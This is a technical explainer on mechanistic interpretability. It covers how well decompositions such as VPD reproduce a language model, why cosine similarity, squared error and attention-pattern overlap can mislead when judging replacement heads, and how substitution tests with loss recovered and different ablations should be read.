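Some of the six parts carry the information that "princess" is female to the next token, while others respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. The six parts pass both easier tests and also predict "her" after "The lady lost". However, they give "her" a much higher probability than the model does, because removing everything else also removes the computations that raise the probability of other words. The larger set also makes the probability of "her" too high, because its parts were selected to make that probability high rather than to match the original probabilities.

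### How well the parts reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with six heads per layer, which they trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these are ever used, and on average 205 have an importance above zero at a given token.

| What stays in the model (remainder removed) | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
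|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original training after which the model first reached the same loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a difference of 0.01 corresponds to almost a fifth of the compute. The measure is therefore useful for checking losses that look nearly identical.

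The 82% figure comes from running all the parts together, so it shows only that they add up to roughly the original weights. The claim that about 205 parts are enough for each token depends on the fourth row of the table, where perplexity rises from about 15 to 19, no better than the original model after 12% of its training. Random strengths give a better result partly because they leave the supposedly unneeded parts half on, and partly because VPD trains on random strengths but never on this stricter selection.

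Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other published figure for comparison. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4. VPD replaces every layer and recovers a similar share, but the comparison is not very informative because GPT-4 is much larger and was trained very differently.

The results are much worse when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. With *r* values shared across a batch of 128 texts, the KL divergence from the original model was:

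| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than one that ignores the text, even though the removals only involve parts that the predictor had marked as at least partly dispensable. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at this level. They don't know how robust a faithful decomposition needs to be, and suggest protecting against the removals that people might actually want to make.

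They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less under all three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained VPD on the model's final outputs and the transcoders to imitate each layer separately. With matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it still performed better when the test differed from the training.

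VPD did have a clearer advantage in that the number of parts it used stayed about the same when more were available. Transcoders with more features tend to split general features into narrower ones, so the number in use keeps growing. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of parts, it used 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time. (They counted parts in use differently here, which may be why the total is below 10,000.) The stable count suggests that the number reflects something about the model and not just the capacity of the method. But the comparison covers only MLPs, so it isn't evidence that VPD describes attention heads better than its rivals do.

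### How several heads attend to the previous token

For attention, the advantage of VPD is that one part can span all the heads in a layer. A query part reads one direction in the residual stream and writes to the queries of all six heads at once, and a key part does the same for keys. Leaving aside the remainder and the usual scaling, one head's score between tokens at positions *m* and *n* is a sum over pairs of parts:

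$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (x_m \cdot v_c)\;\big(u_c\, R_{m-n}\, u_{c'}^{\top}\big)\;(x_n \cdot v_{c'})$$

Here *c* runs over query parts and *c′* over key parts, and $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the slices that belong to this head. The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the parts. The middle factor depends on the head and, through the rotation $R_{m-n}$, on the distance between the tokens. One can calculate the middle factor separately for each distance, so rotary encodings are not the obstacle they were for the token tables of Huang and colleagues.

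Layer 1, the second of the four, uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which make 720 pairs. One of its heads is a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token before. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour mainly to query part 316 and key part 329, which have an importance above zero at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Since both are active at almost every token, the score they add depends mostly on the distance between tokens and is highest for nearby ones.

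When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query part 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Removing any other query part made no noticeable difference. A Python program that describes the previous-token head would get that head's main pattern right, but it would not show that neighbouring heads use the same weights to do a weaker version of the same thing.

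The heads probably don't all carry the same information forward. The directions their OV parts read from overlap about as little as random directions, which would let the layer move more information than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

The same part can contribute to more than one behaviour. Query part 316 also works with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, with some heads attending a few tokens back and others much further.

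Other pairs respond to specific words. Query part 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seemed", and key part 218 responds to the word "it". Their combined score is high when a linking verb follows "it", mainly in one head and less so in another. The query part responds just as strongly to the verb in "she is", but the predictor usually gives it no importance there because there is no matching key. The pair is not very selective, so a verb late in a passage may attend to an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence.

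### Rewriting one part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's behavior by editing one part of an MLP. This part is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and rarely on anything else, including ordinary colons. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that raises the probability of "o". The model then tended to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o".

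For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small additions to the same weight matrix to produce the same change without disturbing other predictions. An addition trained on 10 examples caused less disturbance than the manual edit near the emoticons, but more in the rest of the text. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit in both places. They call the task cherry-picked, since the model happened to have several parts devoted to emoticons, and they had not tried any other editing technique. The manual edit shows that their description of this part was accurate enough to predict the effect of changing it. It provides no evidence about attention, and one successful edit is not enough to show that thousands of other descriptions are accurate.

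### Weights with labels

The parts are readable in a weaker sense than a program is. Each consists of two long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader on their own, so people read a label instead, which a person or a language model writes after looking at texts on which the part is active. A program for an attention head calculates the attention pattern from the text, which a label such as "responds to linking verbs" cannot do. Shuffling the labels would not change the loss or KL divergence.

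In one test that does bear on the labels, a language model has to pick out the one text on which a part is inactive from several on which it is active. The parts scored about as well as transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This shows that the texts on which a part is active have something in common, but not that the label describes it correctly. For example, the automatic labels for two query parts in layer 1 left out that both tend to respond just after the first token of a text.

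Bushnaq and colleagues describe good reconstruction as a "necessary (though not sufficient)" condition for mechanistic faithfulness. A decomposition that can't reproduce the model's outputs has either missed real mechanisms or included false ones, but the lookup table shows that perfect outputs don't rule out false mechanisms. VPD has the advantage that its parts come from the model's own architecture and, with the remainder included, add up to the model's weights. They still may not be the right parts, because many sets of rank-one matrices have the same sum, and the choice among them depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a part is and no reason to think their penalties are the best ones.

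Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams show estimates of how strongly one part affects another on a particular text. These estimates can be too low when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. The diagrams are not runnable replacements either, because nobody could compute the model's output from one without running the model. To explain the whole computation, researchers would also have to describe how the parts combine inside softmax and the MLPs' activation functions. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have made only preliminary measurements of this for the MLPs.

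## How cosine similarity, mean squared error and pattern overlap mislead

Most of the projects described so far compare a replacement with the original's internal numbers at some stage. For example, Hayes and colleagues chose their programs by IoU, and Jermyn and colleagues compared transcoders at equal mean squared error. These scores take little compute because they don't require running the rest of the model. But the rest of the model determines which differences matter, so a harmful replacement can score well and a harmless one poorly.

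### Three measures and one small example

Let *a* be the vector that the original component outputs and *b* the replacement's vector. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores how long they are.

Squared error, ‖*a* − *b*‖², is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of *a* and *b*. Mean squared error divides that sum by the number of entries. Both weight every entry equally, so an error of 2 counts the same wherever it occurs.

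Relative error, ‖*a* − *b*‖ / ‖*a*‖, expresses the error as a fraction of the original's length, so it can be used to compare heads with large and small outputs. But it doesn't measure where the error lies or how much the head contributes to the model. An error of 50% may be harmless in a head that contributes almost nothing.

Suppose the original output is (10, 1) and the next layer reads only the second number:

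| Replacement | Cosine similarity | Squared error | Relative error | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | 4 | 0.20 | −1 instead of 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.77 | 81 | 0.90 | 1, as before |
| (12, 1) | 1.00 | 4 | 0.20 | 1, as before |

Suppose the original component outputs (10, 1) and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. Cosine similarity, squared error and relative error all rate a replacement output of (10, −1) far above (1, 1), although (10, −1) reverses the sign of the value the next layer reads and (1, 1) leaves it unchanged. Squared error and relative error also give (10, −1) and (12, 1) the same score, although only (10, −1) changes that value.

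### Shared offsets

The cosine of 0.98 comes almost entirely from the first coordinate. If this head adds about (10, 0) to the residual stream on every text, that part carries no information about the text. Subtracting it from both vectors leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

This step, called centring, doesn't change squared error, because the offset cancels in the difference. But relative error changes if one divides by the length of the centred output. The relative error of (10, −1) then rises from 0.20 to 2, so the error is twice as long as the informative part of the output.

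Subtracting the offset corrects the cosine score of the harmful replacement, but the harmless replacements (12, 1) and (1, 1) still score only 0.45 and 0.11 against the original, because centred cosine depends on the first number, which the next layer doesn't use.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a case of the offset problem while testing measures of how well a written description fits a neuron. They scored each measure by how reliably it ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. When they added 1 to every activation in a vision model trained on photographs of birds, the score of cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their results table. (In the text they report a fall from 99% to 1%, and they don't explain the difference.) The scores of the other measures did not change, including that of Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity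 after centring.

Adding a constant to a neuron's activations can change which description has the highest cosine similarity to them. Suppose the activations on four photographs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and only the fourth photograph shows a red beak. The description "red beak" corresponds to the vector (0, 0, 0, 1), so its cosine with the activations is 1. Adding 1 to each activation gives (1, 1, 1, 2), and the cosine drops to 0.76. The description "bird", which fits all four photographs, then scores higher, at 0.94, even though it doesn't help predict which photographs the neuron responds to.

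Oikarinen and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation, although cosine similarity passed their two main checks, which test for descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. They reason that a neuron's average activation doesn't matter functionally because the next layer's biases could cancel a constant offset. This argument works for describing a neuron but not for replacing a head. Pearson correlation subtracts each side's own average, so a replacement that is wrong by the same amount on every text can still score 1. In a substitution test, nobody adjusts the later biases, so the constant error passes into the rest of the model. Subtracting the original's average from both sides keeps this error in the score.

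### Rescaling one head

Cosine similarity also stays at exactly 1 if a replacement doubles the head's output, but the doubling can change the next layer's input. Layer normalisation would divide out almost all the effect if the whole residual stream doubled, but the head's output is only one term in the stream's sum. If the other components add −1.5 to the second number and the head adds 1, the sum is −0.5. If the head adds 2 instead, the sum flips sign to 0.5.

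### Which errors change the predictions

We can find out which errors matter by following a small error *d* from a component's output to the model's probabilities. The downstream Jacobian, *J*, is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the logit of token *i* changes as entry *j* of the component's output changes. The small error *d* therefore changes the logits by about *u* = *Jd*.

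Let *p* be the original probabilities and *q* the new ones. Softmax gives $q_i = p_i e^{u_i} / \sum_k p_k e^{u_k}$, and putting this into the definition of KL divergence yields

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \ln\Big(\sum_i p_i e^{u_i}\Big) - \sum_i p_i u_i$$

For small *u*, the logarithm is approximately the average of *u* plus half its variance, with each token weighted by its original probability. The average cancels against the last term, which leaves

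$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Jd)^{\top} F\,(Jd), \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

Here diag(*p*) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes. If an error raises every logit equally, the variance is zero and the error has no effect, as with the softmax shifts discussed earlier. An error that changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens has little effect.

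The toy head that reads "the cat sat" shows how much this differs from squared error. The head adds (1.33, 0.58, 0.75) to the stream at "sat". No layers follow it and the stream's three entries are the logits, so *Jd* equals *d*.

| Replacement output | Cosine similarity | Squared error | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token: (2, 0, 2) | 0.90 | 2.35 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
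| Output doubled: (2.66, 1.16, 1.50) | 1.00 | 2.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 added to every entry: (6.33, 5.58, 5.75) | 0.96 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

Squared error ranks these replacements in the reverse order of their effect on the predictions. The replacement with the largest error has no effect on them. The approximation is close to the exact KL divergence even though the errors are not especially small.

Squared error is guaranteed to rank small errors correctly only if every direction matters equally, meaning $J^{\top} F J$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The KL divergence is then a constant times the squared error. Trained models probably don't meet this condition, because later layers respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and barely to others. When the next layer uses only the second of two numbers, as in the first example, *J* has a column of zeros for the first number,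 so errors in that number don't affect the KL divergence.

Both *J* and *p* depend on the text, so an error that is harmless in one sentence can be harmful in another. A head's output at one token can also affect the predictions at every later token, and the error's total effect is the sum over all of them. For large errors, the slopes may no longer apply. A big enough change could move a later head's attention to a different token, which the Jacobian would not predict.

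An error in a component can also do more damage as training proceeds and later layers come to depend on that component. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured this in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in each model's training. They replaced the output of every head wherever the attending token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covers about 65% of the text. The replacement was a prediction that ignores word order and uses only the average attention from one vocabulary entry to another and the average value vector of each entry.

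For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement added almost nothing to the loss. Then both the added loss and the average cosine distance between real and predicted outputs rose sharply, around the time induction heads form. After that, the added loss kept growing, but the cosine distance levelled off in the smallest model and fell in the two larger ones. Anyone judging by cosine similarity alone would have concluded that the replacement had stopped getting worse.

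Adler and colleagues explain that the models had learned to rely on something the average does not supply. This would mean a larger *J* for the same *d*. Their cosine distance also weights every head equally, so it could hide growing errors in a few important heads. Either way, the average cosine failed to track the effect on the model.

### Attention patterns with a sink

Attention patterns also have a shared offset, because many heads put most of their weight on the same sink token. For example, the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), where the first token is the sink, have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and an IoU of 0.82. If we drop the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both scores fall to 0.

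The head's output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose the sink has the short value vector (0, 0.1), and the other two tokens have values of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The row (0.9, 0.1, 0) then produces (0.1, 0.09), while (0.9, 0, 0.1) produces (−0.1, 0.09). The patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the outputs' is −0.10.

Pattern scores can also be too low. If a text contains the word "the" twice and both occurrences have the same value vector, a head can move all its attention weight from one to the other without changing its output, but the IoU of the two patterns would be 0.

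In general, if $A_j$ is the original weight on token *j*, $\hat{A}_j$ the replacement's weight and $v_j$ the value vector, the error in the head's output is

$$d = \sum_j (\hat{A}_j - A_j)\, v_j W_O$$

Scores such as IoU are based on differences in attention weight but don't account for the value vectors, $W_O$, or how later layers use the result.

### How often the sink decides the verdict

Researchers who compare attention patterns rarely report whether they kept the sink, as Papamichalis and Ruane note in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026). They give an example in which this choice reverses the answer. The task is to decide which of two rows is more similar to (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), with the sink again in first place:

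| Candidate row | Cosine, sink kept | Cosine, sink dropped | IoU, sink kept | IoU, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) | 0.969 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.996 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The row (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) divides its attention outside the sink in the same 4:1 ratio as the target. The row (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) matches the target's weight on the sink but has the opposite preference among the other tokens. It looks more similar to the target than (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) does when the sink is kept, but less similar when the sink is dropped. Papamichalis and Ruane did not test IoU, but the last two columns show that its ranking of the two rows also reverses on their example.

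To find out how often this happens in practice, they examined ten pretrained models. For each model they drew 50,000 sets of three heads and asked which of two heads was more similar to the third, once with the sink and once without. Depending on the model and the measure, 17 to 47% of the answers changed. If the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other, about half would change. Here are five of the ten models:

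| Model | Average attention on the sink | Answers changed, cosine | Answers changed, Jensen–Shannon | Answers changed, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 0.04 | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 46% | 44% | 47% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Euclidean distance is the square root of squared error, so selecting a head by either measure always gives the same result.

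These figures come from one averaged row per head, not from individual rows. This type of average exaggerates a shared sink, which is one reason Pythia-70M has a high rate even though only 8% of its attention goes to the sink. The study also compares heads with other heads, not with programs, but choosing a program from a library also requires judging which candidate is closer to a given head. Hayes and colleagues chose among as many as 704 programs for each head of TinyLlama, using a score that includes the sink.

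Strong sinks also compress the scores into a narrow range near the maximum. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that if two rows each put at least 80% of their weight on the sink, their cosine similarity is above 0.94, however the remaining weight is distributed. The matching lower bound for IoU is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. So a replacement for such a head can score 0.94 on cosine similarity or 0.67 on IoU while getting everything except the sink wrong.

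Heavy attention to the first token makes high average IoU scores hard to interpret. In Papamichalis and Ruane's sample, Llama-3.2-3B puts 86% of its attention on the first token. A one-line program that always attends to that token would have an average IoU of at least 0.75 on that sample. Hayes and colleagues report 0.79 on Llama-3B for their best programs, which are meant to describe what the heads do. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different texts and Papamichalis and Ruane counted only attention to the first 64 tokens, which raises the first token's share. Still, anyone reporting the average IoU of a set of programs should include the score of the program that attends only to the first token.

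Published groupings of heads can also depend on whether the sink is included. A 2019 study of BERT clustered the model's heads by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their patterns. When Papamichalis and Ruane repeated the analysis with and without the sink, the agreement between the two groupings was only 0.01 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

### Dropping the sink is not always right

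Papamichalis and Ruane's pruning experiment suggests that dropping the sink is not always best. They removed the 20% of heads that had the most similar counterpart elsewhere in the model, on the theory that such heads are redundant. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised perplexity from 15 to 2,094 when they measured similarity with the sink, but only to 71 without it. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping the sink worked better, with perplexity rising from 20 to 33 with it and to 593 without it.

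Similar attention patterns may be a poor sign that heads are redundant. Two heads can attend to the same tokens but pass on different information, and removing a head also removes the OV part, which determines what it passes on. In half of the 30 tests of Papamichalis and Ruane's sink-free measure, removing random heads did less damage than removing the heads selected with the measure.

Dropping the sink can also magnify differences that don't matter. Without it, the rows (0.999, 0.001, 0) and (0.999, 0, 0.001) have an IoU of 0, just like the rows that put a tenth of their weight elsewhere. Whether a weight of 0.001 matters depends on the value vectors, and rescaling hides how small it was.

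Papamichalis and Ruane solve this by reporting separate distances for the sink and the other tokens, both measured using the logarithms of ratios between weights. The ratio of 0.08 to 0.02 is 4 whether or not the sink is included, so including it doesn't change the distance over the other tokens. The squared distance between two complete rows is then exactly the sum of a part for the sink and a part for the other tokens. In the example above, (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) differs from the target only in the sink part, and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) differs only in the part for the other tokens.

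Log ratios are awkward for readable programs, however, because a rule such as "attend to the previous token" gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero, and zero has no logarithm. Papamichalis and Ruane replace zeros with one millionth, which makes little difference for softmax patterns because they contain few zeros. For a rule with many zeros, the distance would depend heavily on that arbitrary number. A simpler option is to report the error in the sink's weight, the IoU over the other tokens, and the total weight those tokens receive.

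### Error size against measured behaviour

The worked examples show that these scores can mislead, but not how often they do so in real models. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, provides many test cases because every rounded matrix is an imperfect replacement with a known error. In *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026) rounded one layer's query, key, value or output weight matrix at a time in nine language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the relative error of the weights and the change in perplexity, for a total of 3,808 measurements.

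Among matrices of the same type in the same model, the size of the error predicted the change in perplexity very poorly. With simple rounding to 3 bits, it explained a median of 4.4% of the variation in perplexity change, and less than 10% in 27 of the 36 combinations of model and matrix type. A matrix's layer and whether it held query, key, value or output weights were both better predictors than the size of its error.

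Some of this weakness comes from the design. In ten of the 36 combinations, the error was almost the same in every layer, with a standard deviation below 1.5% of the average, so it could not have predicted much. Dewage and colleagues treat these cases as especially clean evidence against using error as a guide. The cases show that nearly equal errors can have very unequal effects, but not that an error ten times as large would be no worse.

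The value matrices accounted for 38 to 51% of the total rise in perplexity in seven of the nine models, although they are one of four matrix types. Dewage and colleagues suggest that an error in the values passes directly into the head's output, while softmax can dampen an error in the queries or keys. If so, this is another case where errors of similar size have different downstream effects.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared reconstruction error with a model's ability to call the right tool. They trained 48 crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that encode the activations of two models together, on Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it that had learned to call external tools through reinforcement learning. They then ran the tool-using model on the reconstructed activations and checked on 100 prompts whether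 it called the right tool.

Crosscoders with lower mean squared error did not reliably show larger gains in correct tool calls. The correlation between error and gain was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.36. More strikingly, reconstruction raised the share of correct calls for all 48 crosscoders, from 19% to 50% on average.

That means the reconstructions did not preserve the original's behaviour, though it may be good news for someone who wants a better tool user. It also limits what the correlation can show about fidelity, because a perfect reconstruction would have left the model at 19%, which the study would have counted as no gain. Testing whether mean squared error predicts fidelity would require comparing the error with how often the original and reconstructed models make the same tool call.

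In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) held more things constant by comparing six autoencoders trained at the same place in Gemma-3 1B. They removed different combinations of active features and tried to predict the effect on the model's behaviour by adding up the individual features' effects. They then checked whether these predictions were better where the autoencoder had reconstructed the activation more accurately.

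Across three tasks, unexplained variance (squared error as a share of the total variance) had almost no relationship with how often a prediction had the wrong sign, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. However, this isn't a substitution test, because Ma and colleagues always left in place the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so the model never ran on the reconstruction alone. The result shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the effects of features add up in a simple way, but it leaves open whether the model's behaviour is preserved when reconstruction is accurate.

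### When error size is a good guide

Squared error works better when the replacements make the same kind of mistake. Averaged over many inputs, and treating $J^{\top} F J$ as roughly constant, the KL divergence is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(J^{\top} F J\, C\big), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\big[d\,d^{\top}\big]$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and *C* records how large the errors are in each direction. If one replacement's errors have the same mix of directions as another's but are twice as long, *C* is four times as large, and so is the KL divergence. Squared error would rank these two correctly.

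This may explain an older result that supports error size as a measure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark split an autoencoder's error into a part that a linear rule could predict from the activation and a part that it could not. They suspected that the unpredictable part was a different kind of error, but that part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

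Another early finding against error size as a measure of fidelity weakened under a fairer baseline. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that autoencoder errors in GPT-2 changed the predictions much more than random errors of the same length, and he called them pathological. Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using random changes that looked more like the model's real activations. In that comparison, the effect of the autoencoder errors was no longer unusually large.

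The original comparison was too easy because a completely random direction lies mostly where later layers read very little. Neither of these 2024 results concerns attention heads, and both are compatible with the formula for KL divergence. They illustrate that calling something "worse than its error suggests" always requires a baseline, and that choosing one involves an assumption about which directions matter.

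### Using several measures and weighting the errors

Since each measure ignores something different, reporting several together makes a misleading score easier to notice. Adler and colleagues do this when they predict the average vector of each vocabulary entry at every layer of a model. They centre all the vectors first, then report four measures:

- cosine similarity, for direction;
- the norm ratio, which compares the lengths of the two vectors;
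- relative error, here the average error divided by the average distance of the true vectors from their overall mean;
- representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how the vectors relate to one another.

Cosine similarity and relative error rank two of the simpler methods tested on Qwen-3-14B in opposite orders. Reusing the first layer's attention at every later layer gave the better cosine similarity (0.59, against 0.43), but giving every vocabulary entry the same average attention gave the better relative error (0.95, against 1.09). A relative error above 1 also means that the first method's predictions were further from the truth, on average, than the overall mean would have been, which cannot be seen from its cosine similarity.

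If a replacement head rotated all of the original head's output vectors in the same way, it would get a perfect RSA score, because the relations between the vectors would not change. Ignoring rotation is useful when comparing vectors inside a head, where the choice of basis is arbitrary. But later layers read fixed directions from the residual stream, so the rotated output would be badly wrong.

All four measures still treat every direction as equally important. One can improve on squared error in the weights by taking into account what a matrix typically receives as input. Dewage and colleagues tried the following, where *W* is the original matrix with *m* outputs and *n* inputs, $W_q$ is the rounded matrix and $x_j$ is input *j*:

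$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(W_{ij} - W_{q,ij}\big)^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[x_j^2\big]$$

An error in a weight now counts for more if that weight usually multiplies a large number. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each averages zero, $\hat{S}$ is exactly the mean squared error of the matrix's output; otherwise it is only an estimate.

For value matrices, the logarithm of $\hat{S}$ explained a median of 20% of the variation in perplexity change, compared with 6% for the unweighted error. For query, key and output matrices, it explained only about 4 or 5%, no better than the unweighted error. So even an estimate of the error in a matrix's output predicted little about the effect on the model. This would be expected if the missing factor is *J*, because $\hat{S}$ accounts for the matrix's inputs but not for what later layers do with its output.

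The quantity $(Jd)^{\top} F (Jd)$ includes that ingredient. One can estimate $Jd$ without calculating all of *J* by running the model with, say, 1% of the error *d* added to the component's output and multiplying the change in the logits by 100. But this takes as much computing as running the model with the whole replacement, which gives the exact KL divergence or change in loss.

Weighted errors are therefore most useful when there are many candidates to compare. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, the average of $J^{\top} F J$ over a sample of texts is a 768 by 768 matrix for each head. One could calculate it once and use it to score every program in a library, provided that the programs' errors are small and don't occur mainly on unusual texts. The weighted score would distinguish a program that gets only the sink right from one that also preserves what later layers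 read.

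## Testing a replacement by running it inside the model

A substitution test runs the replacement in place of the original component and directly measures how much the model's predictions change, which similarity scores can only estimate. The result still depends on several choices that vary across published tests.

### Inputs, outputs and the rest of the model

The test texts must include enough cases where the component matters, because a low average error can hide large errors on rare inputs. The output measure also matters, because the average loss can stay the same while the predictions change. Suppose the original model gives the correct word a probability of 0.4 at two positions, and the altered model gives it 0.2 at the first and 0.8 at the second. The average loss is 0.92 for both models, but if there are only two candidate words at each position, the average KL divergence between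 their predictions is 0.24. Averages over features can also hide errors. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) warn in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that a sparse autoencoder can score 0.99 on such measures while 5% of its features malfunction, provided that the others compensate.

Researchers must also decide whether later heads recompute their attention patterns from the altered residual stream or keep the patterns from the original run. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Qwen-3 0.6B with transcoders and kept the attention patterns and normalisation terms fixed. They report that the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 98.7% of the time. With the patterns fixed, an error in a replaced MLP can't change where later heads attend, so this test is easier to pass than one in which the model recomputes everything.

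The same study shows that a high match may reveal little about individual parts. Mao and colleagues removed the ten features their method had identified as extracting facts from a conversation. In this small model, removing them had almost the same effect as removing random features.

### Loss recovered

A rise in loss is hard to judge without knowing how much there was to lose. Many studies therefore report the loss recovered:

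$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replacement}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

It is 100% if the replacement gives the original loss and 0% if it is no better than ablation.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0, and swapping in the replacement raises it to 3.3. If ablation gives a loss of 10, the replacement recovers 6.7 / 7, or 96%. If ablation gives 3.5, the replacement recovers 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. The model with the replacement is the same in both cases, with a perplexity of 27 compared with the original's 20.

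An ablated loss of 10 is nearly as bad as guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8. Any replacement that keeps the model roughly working will score well against that baseline, so the percentage of loss recovered means little without the original, ablated and replacement losses.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The ablated loss also depends on how one removes the component. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of texts, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another text, often called the donor.

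Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies between the texts and leave the constant information in place. Zero ablation also removes the constant information, and can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Suppose, for example, that a head outputs (5, 1) when the subject of a sentence is singular and (5, −1) when it is plural, and that the two cases are equally common. The logit of "is" is the sum of the two numbers, the logit of "are" is the first minus the second, and a third option has a logit of 0. The 5 makes a verb likely, and the second number determines which verb is more likely. With the original head, the loss is 0.13.

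| Type of ablation | Ablated loss | Loss recovered by (5, ±0.5) | Loss recovered by (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.10 | 81% | 41% |
| Mean | 0.70 | 67% | 0% |
| Resampling, random donor | 1.13 | 81% | 43% |
| Resampling, donor always of the other number | 2.13 | 91% | 72% |

The replacement (5, 0) ignores the text, yet it recovers up to 72% of the loss. Resampling does a lot of damage here because the donor often supplies the wrong number, which is worse than supplying none. Comparing a replacement with mean ablation, or including a constant replacement as a control, is a better test of whether it responds to the text.

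### Scores above 100%

A normalised score above 1 indicates a difference from the original model, not an especially good match. If the score measures loss, the altered model predicts the text better than the original does. If it measures a preference between two answers, the altered model's preference is stronger than the original's.

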